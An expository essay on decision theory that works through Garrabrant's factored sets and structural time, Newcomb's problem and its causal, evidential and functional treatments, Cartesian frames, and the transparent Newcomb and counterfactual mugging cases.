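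The order in which facts are settled can differ from the order in which they happen. Suppose an engineer measures a bearing on Monday with a gauge that sometimes errs, and again on Tuesday with a perfect one, and the bearing doesn't change in between. Tuesday's reading depends only on the wear, while Monday's depends on the wear and the gauge's error, so Tuesday's reading is strictly before Monday's. This makes sense as an order of settling, because the wear had already determined what the perfect gauge would show. But it reverses clock order, and it isn't an order of cause and effect, since neither reading influences the other. It also depends on the second gauge being perfect. If that gauge erred even once in a million readings, its errors would be a further factor, and neither reading would be before the other.

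The order depends on the factorization as well. Take the manager's six possibilities again, and make "failure" one factor. For the other, group the possibilities into three pairs, each with one failure:

| Failure | No failure | Share that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Serviced, fails either way | Serviced, fails only if unserviced | 25% |
| Left alone, fails either way | Left alone, never fails | 14% |
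| Left alone, fails only if unserviced | Serviced, never fails | 33% |

This factorization is valid, and in it tomorrow's failure is strictly before tonight's service. The percentages, which assume that the manager services the machine half the time, count against it. If failure and the choice of pair were independent factors, the share of failures would be the same in every row. Evidence can therefore rule out a factorization, but only by showing a dependence that the factorization excludes.

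Garrabrant also reads the order in a way that has little to do with time. Suppose a symbol is either 0 or 1 and, independently, either blue or green. We could describe it by its number and colour, or we could use the word "bleen" for a symbol that is a blue 0 or a green 1. The word comes from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman about which concepts are fit for predicting the future. With number and colour as factors, both are strictly before "bleen", and Garrabrant takes this as a sign that they are the more basic concepts. A symbol's colour doesn't come earlier in time than its being bleen, so "order of derivation" would describe this use better. It would also fit the bearings, where the average is derived from the separate temperatures.

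Structural time is closer to the order of dependence than to the other orders in a decision problem. It leaves out information, since a factor can be settled long before anyone can learn its value. It also does not order the factors themselves. The machine's disposition may have been fixed since the day it left the factory, and the manager decides tonight, but neither is structurally before the other. Orthogonality implies that her choice does not affect the disposition, which may be all she needs to know to choose an act, but it does not determine whether the disposition is already fixed at nine o'clock.

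## When a prediction of the act comes first

In most models, an agent chooses and others then respond. A good predictor responds in advance, so the forecast comes before the choice even though it depends on how the agent will reason. The standard example is *Newcomb's problem*, named after the physicist William Newcomb. Nozick (1969) first discussed it in print, in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*.

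An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Earlier, a predictor examined her, forecast her choice, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it forecast that she would take that box alone. She knows all this except what the predictor forecast.

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
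|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Nozick's predictor is a being from another planet that, as far as the agent knows, has never been wrong about her. Suppose instead that it is right 99 per cent of the time. Her expected payoffs, conditional on each act, are

- one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- both boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

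Yet in each column, taking both boxes pays 1,000 more than taking one. This conflict arises with any predictor that is more than 50.05 per cent accurate, because taking one box then has the higher conditional expectation.

The predictor's 99 per cent accuracy has to hold separately for people who take one box and for people who take both, a condition that Neal (2026) sets out with several others in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. If 99 per cent of people took one box, a predictor with no skill could be right 99 per cent of the time by always forecasting one box. The opaque box would then always be full, and nobody would have a reason to leave the $1,000. The agent must also have plenty of time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, because earlier thoughts could influence the forecast. What she knows about herself, such as an initial leaning towards one box, must not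 change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy for either act.

### The causal argument

The argument for taking both boxes has three premises:

1. The opaque box is already full or already empty, and nothing the agent does now can change which.
2. In either case, she gets 1,000 more by taking both boxes.
3. If one act does better than another in every state that her choice does not affect, she should prefer it.

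The first premise applies the *fixity of the past* to the box. The third premise is dominance, restricted to states that the choice cannot affect. The manager who refused to service her machine applied dominance to states that her choice did affect, but taking a box doesn't affect what is in it.

*Causal decision theory* turns the argument into a general rule. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from conditionals of the form "if I were to do *a*, then *c* would happen". They weight each outcome by the probability of such a conditional:

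U(A) = sum over every outcome O of P(if she did A, O would result) × u(O)

Dorst's *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* quotes a test for causal independence. A state is causally independent of the choice between two acts if it would hold under one exactly when it would hold under the other. The contents of the box meet this condition. If q is the agent's probability that the box is full, the expected value of taking one box is 1,000,000q and that of taking both is 1,000,000q + 1,000, so she should take both whatever q is.

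This formula assumes that there is always a fact about which outcome an act would produce. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, shows what happens otherwise. Suppose someone offers $1 if a coin lands heads and charges $100 for the bet. If no fact settles how the coin would land, "you would lose $99" and "you would lose $100" are both false. Each gets probability zero, and the terrible bet comes out as worth zero. David Lewis avoided this by letting his dependency hypotheses specify the chances of outcomes under each act instead of the outcomes themselves. In his version,

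U(A) = sum over every dependency hypothesis K of P(K) × V(A and K)

where V(A and K) is the value the agent expects if she does A and K is true. For the boxes, the two hypotheses are "full whatever I do" and "empty whatever I do". Lewis insisted on P(K) and not P(K | A), so the act's value as evidence about the past has no influence on the weights.

The rule depends on how we read the conditionals. *Two-boxing is irrational* describes someone obsessive about getting eight hours of sleep, who goes to bed at midnight and gets up at eight. It seems true that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten. Read in this *backtracking* way, "if I took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it" also seems true, which casts doubt on premise 1. The paper accepts that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate a reading that keeps the past fixed, but stipulating what the conditionals mean doesn't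 explain why an agent should choose by them.

### The evidential reply

*Evidential decision theory* uses Jeffrey's formula, which gives the 990,000 and 11,000 above and so favours taking one box. Its defenders can accept that the contents are fixed, but they reject premise 3. They think dominance requires states to be probabilistically independent of the act, and the act is strong evidence about the contents. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, both theories maximise expected utility and differ only in the states they use. Evidential decision theory uses states that are probabilistically independent of the acts, and causal decision theory uses states that are causally independent of them. Each side accuses the other of a mistake like that of the student who sees no point in studying.

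With other columns, the dominance disappears:

| | Forecast right | Forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |

The forecast has a 0.99 probability of being right and a 0.01 probability of being wrong whichever act the agent chooses, so an evidential theorist can treat these columns as states. A causal theorist cannot, because the agent's choice affects which column she is in. If the box is full, taking it alone makes the forecast right and taking both boxes makes it wrong.

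Evidential theorists also point to results. People who take one box leave with 990,000 on average, and people who take both leave with 11,000. Lewis named this challenge "Why ain'cha rich?", and the usual answer is that the predictor rewards irrationality. Among people whose box was full, those who took both left with more, and the same is true among people whose box was empty. The results therefore favor taking one box if we group people by their choice, but taking both if we group them by whether the box was full. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) writes that he accepted the usual answer for decades before coming to find it self-pitying. Jeffrey also changed his mind about the problem, several times.

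Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defended evidential decision theory in a 2014 book, called even a version of this problem with a 90 per cent accurate predictor science fiction. If he is right, the problem is a poor reason to abandon a theory meant for real agents. Neal disagrees, arguing that a predictor could do well enough by using statistical patterns in people's histories and in simple measurements of them, and that people should clearly take both boxes in such a case.

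Neal thinks near-perfect accuracy is different because it would require simulating the agent's thoughts. If a simulation of a mind is conscious, someone facing the boxes cannot tell whether she is the real participant or the simulated one. Suppose she gives each a probability of 1/2 and cares only about how much the real participant receives. If she is simulated, taking one box puts 1,000,000 in the real box. If she is real, taking one box costs her 1,000. Taking one box is then better by 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500 on average, so causal decision theory recommends it. This works because the physical order has changed, since the choice she is making may be the simulated one, which happens before the predictor fills the box.

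### A decision that causes the forecast

Spohn reaches one-boxing within causal decision theory, without simulations. He separates the act of taking a box from the decision behind it, which he describes as a complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. Since the act and the forecast are correlated and neither causes the other, they should have a common cause. Ellery Eells had assumed that this was an unknown factor that separately influenced the decision and the forecast. On that assumption, an agent who knows her own decision learns nothing more about the factor from her act, so she has no reason to leave the $1,000. Spohn suggests that the decision itself is the common cause. In that case, deciding on one box makes it likely that the box is full, and the figures of 990,000 and 11,000 measure the effects of the two decisions.

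He compares three stories about smoking. If smoking causes cancer, a person should not smoke. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, and smoking is harmless, abstaining is useless. If the desire itself causes cancer, independently of smoking, a rational person should avoid having the desire, and so won't smoke. Spohn thinks Newcomb's problem resembles the third story, while Eells thinks it resembles the second.

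Spohn finds his point easier to see in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers $10,000 to anyone who intends, by midnight, to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of sickness. A device reads the person's intention at midnight, and the payment doesn't depend on whether she drinks. By noon she has no reason to drink, and if she foresees this, she seems unable to form the intention. Spohn replies that being truly decided includes refusing to reconsider. A person who decides this way before midnight gets the money and then drinks. She behaves like McClennen's resolute chooser, but her justification is causal because her decision produces the payment.

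The agent in front of the boxes may hear of the problem only after the predictor has acted, which raises the question of when she decided. Spohn answers that she may have been committed all along without having thought about it, much as most people believed that there are no polar bears in Africa before anyone asked them. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. Neal objects that the time for deliberation is there so that people can reconsider a view they already hold and reach a different one. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also supports taking one box, but it reaches that conclusion by adding non-causal knowledge to a causal graph. Its author considers this approach closer to Nozick's story.

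### Choosing a rule or the result of a computation

An agent who could bind herself before the predictor examined her should bind herself to taking one box. Causal and evidential theorists agree on this because the binding would influence the forecast. Some theorists also hold that she should act on the best rule even if she never bound herself to it. On this view, she evaluates a policy, and the forecast responds to it.

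*Functional decision theory* evaluates the result of a computation instead. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) draws a graph in which the agent's disposition influences both the forecast and the act. A causal theorist who evaluates an act removes the arrow from the disposition to the act, and so treats the act as unrelated to the forecast. The argument for keeping the connection runs as follows:

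1. The agent's act is the result of a computation.
2. The forecast comes from the same computation, or from a close approximation to it.
3. A computation has the same result wherever and whenever it runs.
4. If the agent's computation resulted in "one box", the forecast would therefore almost certainly be "one box" too.
5. The agent should act on whichever result would be best.

Two calculators given the same calculation will show the same number, although neither affects the other. The difficulty is in step 4. If one calculator correctly shows 56 for 7 × 8, it is unclear what the other would show if 7 × 8 were 54. Likewise, if the agent's computation in fact results in "both boxes", it is mathematically impossible for it to result in "one box". Functional decision theory needs an account of what would follow if it did, whereas causal decision theory doesn't, because it changes only the act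 and not the computation.

### Where the loops come from

*Saving Time*, Garrabrant's 2021 post for MIRI, traces the confusion about Newcomb's problem to our wanting to treat the decision as coming before the filling of the boxes, although physically it comes after. A simulation of every atom in the room would show the boxes being filled first. But some of those atoms make up an agent, and Garrabrant thinks that agent should not choose as though she could change nothing.

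The order of deliberation can differ from the order in time without creating a loop. In Filan's interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Garrabrant describes the ordinary problem with a perfect predictor using one variable, what the agent does, which affects both how the box is filled and what the agent chooses. This variable has a single position in the order of deliberation, and the problem seems circular only because the order in time is reversed. A loop arises if the agent can also work out what the predictor will forecast. If she plans to do the opposite, no combination of an act and a correct forecast is consistent, just as no pair of acts was consistent when Alice copied Bob and Bob did the opposite of Alice. If she plans to do what is forecast, two combinations are consistent.

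Garrabrant's clearest loop involves two programs playing a *Prisoner's Dilemma*. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. (*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) groups the version played between twins with Newcomb's problem, because in both the agent's act is evidence about something it does not cause.) The programs can read each other's code, and each is a "FairBot", which searches for a proof that the other will cooperate and cooperates if it finds one.

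If each program ran the other to see what it would do, neither would ever finish. Using proofs instead avoids this because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. If a proof system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is that both programs cooperate.

1. Suppose C is provable. Then each program can find a proof that the other cooperates.
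2. Each program therefore cooperates, so C is true.
3. The proof system can carry out this reasoning about the programs, so it can prove "if C is provable, C is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, it can prove C. If the programs search for long enough, they find the proofs they need, and both cooperate.

The programs can run in separate rooms, so there is no loop in clock time, but each cooperates because the other does. Having several kinds of "before" doesn't remove this problem. We could try to say that the first program's cooperation comes first from one point of view and the second's from the other, but Garrabrant is not sure which direction he would assign to which program, and he thinks the loop is an important part of the structure.

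Other loops appear when a model leaves out dates. For example, a machine's condition influences whether the manager services it, and servicing it influences its condition. With a separate variable for each night, the loop becomes an ordinary sequence. Garrabrant still regards the undated picture as a useful summary.

### Putting the coarse version first

Garrabrant's proposed cure is to separate an event from a less detailed version of it:

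| Apparent loop | First | Then | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent chooses by the effects of her act | Rough model of the effects | The choice | The actual effects |
| Newcomb's problem | Rough model of the act | The filling of the box | The actual act |
| Two FairBots | Proof that both cooperate | The detailed runs of the programs | |

When the manager imagines tomorrow's breakdown, she imagines only that the machine stops, not the hour or the noise. This rough picture leads her to have the machine serviced, and the service affects the actual day in all its detail. This is circular only if we treat the picture and the day as the same thing. Similarly, if an agent examines a prediction of her own reasoning, the prediction must leave out some steps of that reasoning, because examining it is one of the steps.

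Causal graphs represent this badly. If a rough variable is a function of a detailed one, the arrow naturally runs from the detailed variable to the rough one, which is the wrong direction for all three rows of the table. A modeller could instead put the rough variable first and omit that arrow. But she could then add a second copy of the rough variable after the detailed one, and nothing in the graph would stop her from swapping the copies.

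In a factored set, two variables that always carry the same information are the same partition, so they have the same history. Any set of factors that determines a detailed variable also determines every rougher version of it. The rougher variable's history is therefore contained in the detailed one's, so the rougher variable can't come later in structural time. Suppose one factor settles how many boxes the agent takes and another settles which hand she uses. "One box or two" then comes strictly before the full description of her act. With a perfect predictor, the forecast is the same variable as "one box or two", so it also comes strictly before the full description.

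However, real models can be mistaken. Filan raises this point in the interview, and Garrabrant agrees that a noisy approximation of an event is not a function of it, so the guarantee no longer holds. A reader's comment on *Saving Time* makes the same complaint about agency in general, arguing that someone who loses money on shares acted on a faulty forecast, not on the future. We need the probabilities to place a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time.

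### A fallible predictor in a factored set

The following calculation applies Garrabrant's inference rule to invented figures and is not from his paper. Suppose 70 per cent of people take one box and the predictor misjudges 1 per cent of people, whichever choice they make. The factors are the act and the predictor's error, which together determine the forecast.

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
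|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 0.693 | 0.007 |
| Takes both | 0.003 | 0.297 |

The error is independent of the act, since it has probability 0.01 in both rows, but it depends on the forecast. A forecast of one box is wrong with probability 0.003 ÷ 0.696, or 0.4 per cent, and a forecast of both with probability 0.007 ÷ 0.304, or 2.3 per cent. The bearing test with symmetric errors has the same pattern, so the same rule places the act strictly before the forecast, even though the forecast comes first in clock time.

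The result depends on who makes the mistakes. Suppose instead that the predictor reads everyone's inclination perfectly, 70 per cent of people are inclined to take one box, and 1 per cent of people later act against their inclination. The table contains the same four numbers, but 0.003 and 0.007 swap places. Errors are now independent of the forecast but not of the act, so the rule puts the forecast first. If the predictor misreads 1 per cent of inclinations and, independently, 1 per cent of people act against their inclination, the errors depend on both variables and the rule gives no order.

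| Who errs | Error rate for one-boxers and two-boxers | Error rate for forecasts of one and of both | Inferred order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | 1%, 1% | 0.4%, 2.3% | Act first |
| Agent | 0.4%, 2.3% | 1%, 1% | Forecast first |
| Both | 1.4%, 3.3% | 1.4%, 3.3% | None |

The rule would also fail if the two acts were exactly equally probable, as it did with the bearings. Garrabrant sets such a balance aside as a coincidence in his method, but in the interview he concedes that a reasoner may assign a probability of exactly one half because she has no reason to favour either side, which is the position of an undecided agent.

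Under the first row of the table, if the agent treats her act as a factor she can change while the predictor's error stays the same, then switching from both boxes to one fills the box, so she should take one. A causal theorist can accept all the probabilities and still reject this use of them. In the theorist's view, the act is a late, perfect sign of the agent's inclination, and the forecast is an early, imperfect one. They are like the perfect gauge on Tuesday and the faulty gauge on Monday, where Tuesday's reading was structurally first but influenced nothing on Monday. The structural order shows that the forecast depends on whatever settles the act, but not whether the agent still controls that when she stands before the boxes.

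The order also doesn't affect what the theories recommend. In all three rows, the conditional expectation is above 985,000 for one box and below 34,000 for both, so evidential decision theory recommends one box. Causal decision theory recommends both boxes in every row, because the contents are fixed regardless of who made the mistakes. An agent who took one box when the act came first and both when the forecast came first would be following a third theory, and she would need a reason to care whether the rare errors were the predictor's or her own.

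### Changing one thing and holding the rest fixed

Suppose an agent took one box, as predicted, and wonders what would have happened if she had taken both. In a factored set, this question has a single answer if her act is *counterfactable*, meaning it fixes every factor in its history.

If the factors are the act and the predictor's error, the act is counterfactable. Changing it and keeping the error the same gives an agent who takes both boxes, as forecast, and receives 1,000. If the factors are her inclination and whether she slips, the act is not counterfactable, because she could have taken both boxes in two ways:

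- with the other inclination and no slip, which leaves the opaque box empty and gives her 1,000;
- with the same inclination and a slip, which leaves it full and gives her 1,001,000.

The first answer is the backtracking one, and the second keeps the past fixed. The question "what if I had taken both?" can be read either way, which helps explain why each side finds its own answer obvious.

A weaker condition is often enough. Garrabrant calls X counterfactable relative to W if, once we know X, the factors behind X are orthogonal to W. How we change X then makes no difference to W. For example, the average temperature of several bearings isn't counterfactable, since many combinations of temperatures have the same average. But an alarm that responds only to the average reacts the same way to all of them, so the average is counterfactable relative to the alarm. In the model where only the predictor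 errs, the forecast is counterfactable relative to the contents of the opaque box, because it determines them, but not relative to the agent's winnings. Changing a correct forecast of one box to a forecast of both leaves her with nothing if we do it by adding an error, and with 1,000 if we do it by changing her act.

Garrabrant also defines *conditional time*, an order that depends on what we take as given. X is before Y given an event E if X's history given E is contained in Y's history given E. This can remove some apparent loops. Suppose a coin decides whether Alice or Bob moves first. The first mover chooses 0 or 1 by inclination, and the second copies the first or does the opposite, depending on their own inclination. Let the coin and the two inclinations be the factors. Each act's history then contains all three, so the acts are tied, and each is before the other.

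| | History of Alice's act | History of Bob's act |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | Coin, both inclinations | Coin, both inclinations |
| Given heads (Alice first) | Alice's inclination | Both inclinations |
| Given tails (Bob first) | Both inclinations | Bob's inclination |

If the coin lands heads, Alice's act is strictly before Bob's, and if it lands tails, Bob's is strictly before Alice's. Conditioning can also reverse the order in Newcomb's problem. When only the predictor errs, the act is strictly before the forecast. But given a forecast of "one box", the forecast can no longer vary, so its history is empty. The act's history then contains both the act and the error, so the forecast is strictly before the act. The order reverses because the forecast is treated as known, without any change in what influences what. Garrabrant says it is unclear whether conditional time has any important philosophical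 meaning, though he thinks it plausible.

### An order of events or an order of solving

One reader objected in a comment on *Saving Time* that this kind of time is a property of the method for finding solutions, not of what the solutions describe. A person solving a crossword may fill in 12 across before 3 down, but neither word comes before the other in the finished puzzle. Newcomb's problem is also a set of constraints: the forecast has to match the act, the contents have to match the forecast, and the act has to follow from the agent's plan. Another solver could take them in a different order and reach the same answer.

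The comment compared the process to building a *fixed point*, a description that stays the same when we apply all the constraints to it again. With a perfect predictor, we start with everything unknown. If the agent plans to take one box, the first round of applying the constraints settles the act, the second settles the forecast and the third settles the contents, so the act is settled first although it happens last. If she plans to do whatever was forecast, no round settles anything, although two complete solutions exist. If she plans to do the opposite of what was forecast, everything also stays unknown, and no complete solution exists. Whether the problem has an order of solving therefore depends on the agent's plan.

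In this process, each description contains everything in the one before it and possibly more. The comment suggested that this order, from less information to more, was the relevant kind of time in decisions, though not much like time. The order is close to Garrabrant's solution, in which the rough version of an event precedes the detailed one, but it doesn't reproduce everything he wants. If two FairBots' acts both start as unknown, they would stay unknown under this simple procedure. The two cooperate only because Löb's theorem supplies a proof, which the procedure does not find.

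In May 2022 the commenter added a note saying that they now took the idea more seriously, and that perhaps agents should actually follow an order of deliberation when they reason, not merely be describable afterwards as if they had. This claim is stronger than Garrabrant's inference rule can support, because the rule infers an order from how acts and forecasts vary together, while the suggestion would constrain how an agent uses a forecast while she is still deciding.

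## What an agent can treat as settled when it acts

An agent who has seen a test result normally treats it as settled. She drops the possibilities it rules out and chooses based on what could still happen. This works for the manager and her machine, but it is less obviously right when a predictor arranged the result based on how she would respond to it, or when her response to this result would have mattered had the result been different. Garrabrant has proposed two formal accounts of what an agent can treat as settled. The earlier one starts from the agent's options and has no dates or information sets.

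### Options and environments

A *Cartesian frame* over a set of possible worlds consists of

- a set of options for the agent;
- a set of environments;
- a function that assigns a world to every pair of an option and an environment.

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) presents a Cartesian frame as a generalised decision table, with a row for each option, a column for each environment and the resulting world in each cell. The table shows what an agent could do, but without probabilities or utilities it doesn't determine what she should do. Identical rows count as one option, and identical columns count as one environment. The columns need not be states of nature, because an environment can respond to the agent.

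In an example from Garrabrant's post on time in Cartesian frames (on the page *Category-theory-first approaches*), Yosef and Zoe write a three-digit binary number. Yosef picks the first digit, Zoe sees it and picks the second, and Yosef sees hers and picks the third.

| Yosef's first digit, then third | Zoe picks 0 | Zoe picks 1 | Zoe copies the first digit | Zoe reverses the first digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
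| 0, then 0 | 000 | 010 | 000 | 010 |
| 0, then 1 | 001 | 011 | 001 | 011 |
| 0, then copy Zoe | 000 | 011 | 000 | 011 |
| 0, then reverse Zoe | 001 | 010 | 001 | 010 |
| 1, then 0 | 100 | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| 1, then 1 | 101 | 111 | 111 | 101 |
| 1, then copy Zoe | 100 | 111 | 111 | 100 |
| 1, then reverse Zoe | 101 | 110 | 110 | 101 |

In a decision tree, Yosef would have 32 plans, because each plan specifies a first digit, plus a third digit for each of the four possible combinations of the first two digits. Plans that differ only in the third digits they specify for the first digit he doesn't pick produce identical rows, which leaves eight options.

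An agent can *observe* the answer to a question if it can make its choice depend on that answer in every possible way. More exactly, for any assignment of options to answers, the agent must have a single option that always gives the same world as the option assigned to the true answer. At the start, Yosef cannot observe Zoe's digit. He has to write the first digit before she writes hers, so he has no option that gives 000 if she picks 0 and 110 if she picks 1. But he can use her digit when he picks the third, and the frame needs a way to show this.

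Garrabrant's solution is to move the first digit to the environment's side, which he calls externalizing it. The four environments are now the four possible pairs of first and second digits. An option assigns a third digit to each pair, so Yosef has 2⁴ = 16 options, and the first two digits are observable. Yosef gains options even though he loses control of a digit, because he no longer decides which first digit he will face, so his rule for 0 and his rule for 1 both matter.

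### Less control, more observation

The same step gives a way to represent the passage of time. Let the worlds be complete courses of events, and for any moment put two of them in the same part if they agree up to that moment. Each moment then has a partition, and later moments have finer ones. Externalizing everything that a moment's partition distinguishes gives the frame of the agent from that moment onward:

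| Moment | Options | Environments | Digits Yosef can observe | Digits he can control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 4 | None | First and third |
| After the first digit | 16 | 4 | First and second | Third |
| After all three | 1 | 8 | All | None |

An agent controls a fact if it can guarantee that the fact is true and can also guarantee that it is false. Garrabrant proves that along any such sequence of partitions, the agent never gains control and never loses observations. If Yosef can guarantee something once he no longer chooses the first digit, he can guarantee it whatever that digit is, so he could have guaranteed it from the start. If he could make his choices depend on a fact at the start, he can still do so after any given first digit. An agent can't observe a fact it controls, because it could then plan to make the fact true if it is false and false if it is true.

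This apparent derivation of an arrow of time from options alone has two gaps. First, Yosef never controlled Zoe's digit, so externalizing it as well changes nothing, and his frame is the same just before she writes it as just after. Second, the frame can't show whether he has a good memory. If he will have forgotten his own first digit by the time he picks the third, he still starts with the same eight rows, since he needs no memory to combine a fixed first digit with a rule about Zoe's. But externalizing the first digit then gives him sixteen options, twelve of which require him to remember it.

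In his post, Garrabrant called this treatment of time only his favourite so far. A year later, in his paper on factored sets, he judged that Cartesian frames "mostly" fail to capture a meaningful notion of time and that factored sets succeed. A factored set with two factors is in effect a Cartesian frame with neither factor labelled as the agent. In his interview with Filan, he explains that frames assume someone could vary the agent and the environment independently, and that he became interested in orthogonality because he wanted to derive this. But he also says that he finds it harder to define an agent in a factored set than he did before.

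### Deleting possibilities or telling them apart

A sequence of finer partitions is one of two ways to picture time passing. Suppose Yosef writes 0, then Zoe writes 1, then Yosef writes 1. In the first and more familiar picture, eight possible numbers shrink to four, then two, then one. This is *updating*, in which the agent deletes whatever she has learned is false, as in the decision trees whose points are shrinking sets of courses. In the second picture, the sequence of partitions, all eight numbers remain, first in one group, then in two, four and finally eight, as Yosef becomes able to treat more of them differently. In his post, Garrabrant calls the first picture additive and the second multiplicative, and prefers the second.

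For ordinary problems the pictures lead to the same acts. Take the manager who sees the engineer's test result. The expected cost of any rule she might follow is

0.4 × (cost of what she does if the bearing is worn) + 0.6 × (cost of what she does if it is sound)

She can reduce each term without changing the other, and the best rule is still to service only a worn bearing. A manager who updates on learning that the bearing is worn drops the second term and divides the first by 0.4. The average cost is then 35 with a service and 100 without one.

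The separation fails if the cost with a sound bearing depends on what she *would have done* with a worn one. An updating agent ignores that effect once she sees that the bearing is worn. An *updateless* agent takes it into account. She evaluates whole rules with the probabilities she had before she observed anything, then follows the best rule whatever she sees. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* points out that she has to both choose a rule instead of an act and stop conditioning on her observations. An agent who chooses a rule but still conditions on what she has seen will nearly always do what she would have done if she had chosen an act.

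### What it takes to observe an event

When is it safe, then, for an agent to treat an event as settled? Garrabrant gives a definition in terms of factored sets. Let A be the agent's choice, E an event, and W a variable that contains everything the agent cares about. A *observes* E with respect to W if

- A is orthogonal to whether E occurs, so the choice makes no difference to the event;
- A is orthogonal to W given that E does not occur, so the choice makes no difference to anything that matters in that case.

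An agent who meets both conditions can choose as though E were certain. If E turns out to be false, she has lost nothing by ignoring that possibility.

For the manager with the test result, let the factors be the bearing's condition, what she does if it is worn, what she does if it is sound, and any randomness in how well a service works. Her choice for a worn bearing does not affect the wear, and if the bearing is sound, the cost depends only on her choice for a sound bearing. Her choice for a worn bearing therefore observes that the bearing is worn. If she leaves the result in its envelope, she has one choice for both conditions. That choice still does not affect the wear, but it affects the cost when the bearing is sound, so it does not observe anything about the wear.

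An agent can observe the answer to a whole question only if its choice is orthogonal to the answer and divides into parts, one for each possible answer, with each part making a difference only if its answer is true. The manager's rule divides this way, into one part for worn bearings and one for sound bearings.

The definition of "observes" doesn't require anybody to see anything. The night watchman's choice of route past the machine has no effect on the wear or the cost. If W is the cost, his choice "observes" the result in the sealed envelope, although he doesn't know what it is. "Can safely assume" would be a better name than "observes". An agent also needs this relation when she is deciding what to hold fixed.

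### Two open boxes

The *transparent Newcomb problem*, which *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) takes from a 2006 book by Gary Drescher, is Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. One box holds 1,000. The predictor has put 1,000,000 in the other if and only if it predicted that the agent would leave the 1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent walks in and sees that both boxes are full.

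Most people think she should take both. Causal decision theory agrees, and here so does evidential decision theory, because her act can't be news about contents she is looking at. But with a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time, people who would take both rarely see two full boxes:

- taking both whatever she sees: 11,000, as in the original problem
- taking one box if both are full, and otherwise both: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010

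Under the factored-set definition, this problem violates the condition that the choice make no difference to the event, because whether the box is full depends on what she would do if she saw it full. The other condition holds, because if the box is empty, what she would have done with a full one has no effect on her winnings. She therefore can't treat the full box as settled when she makes this choice, even though she can see it and the predictor filled it yesterday.

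*Functional Decision Theory* supports taking one box by comparing the problem with Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers him a lift to the city if he will pay her 1,000 on arrival. She can't enforce the promise, but she detects lies 99 per cent of the time. Being left behind is as bad for the traveller as losing 1,000,000. Once in the city he gains nothing by paying. If he foresees that he won't pay, he can't honestly promise to, and the driver will almost certainly leave him. The payoffs have the same structure as in the box problem, yet many people who would take both boxes think the traveller should pay. The comparison gives some support to taking one box, though gratitude and the promise may partly explain why people judge the two cases differently. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the moral overtones.

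Causal decision theorists also argue from the value of information. In Newcomb's problem, an evidential agent who can't see the boxes' contents takes one box and usually gets rich, so she would pay not to see them. A rational agent shouldn't pay to avoid free information, although a sophisticated chooser with Allais's preferences would do the same.

None of this depends much on how a theory represents the link between act and forecast. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* compares evidential, causal and functional decision theory, each in an updating and an updateless version. In the transparent problem, all three updating versions delete the possibilities that the full box rules out and take both boxes, while all three updateless versions keep those possibilities and take one box.

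### Paying after the coin has landed

Vladimir Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, described a case in which the agent has no influence on the event. Omega, a predictor that never lies, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If the coin lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. She learns all this only after the coin has landed tails, and must then decide whether to pay.

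Before the toss, a rule of paying is worth

0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950

and a rule of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, paying costs 100 and brings her nothing. Nesov adds that the deal will never recur and that the coin was practically bound to land tails, so she can't console herself with future rewards or with another version of herself who received the money.

Her choice doesn't affect the coin. But if the coin lands heads, what she would have done on tails decides whether she gets 10,000. So it is the other condition that fails here:

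| Event | Does the choice affect whether it occurs? | Does the choice matter if it doesn't occur? |
|---|---|---|
| The test shows a worn bearing | No | No |
| The second box is full | Yes | No |
| Omega's coin lands tails | No | Yes |

The argument for paying usually starts from commitment. If the agent had heard of the deal in time, she would have committed herself to paying, for example by signing a contract to forfeit 1,000 if she refused. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe choosing a policy as essentially what causal decision theory itself would prescribe in advance, to keep the agent's later choices in line with her present aims. An agent who does what she would have committed to gets the same benefit without foresight or contracts. A participant in the online discussion *counterfactual mugging* who works on self-modifying AI puts this in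 terms of stability, arguing that an agent that would refuse, and that can rewrite its own decision procedure, will rewrite it to pay in future cases of this kind.

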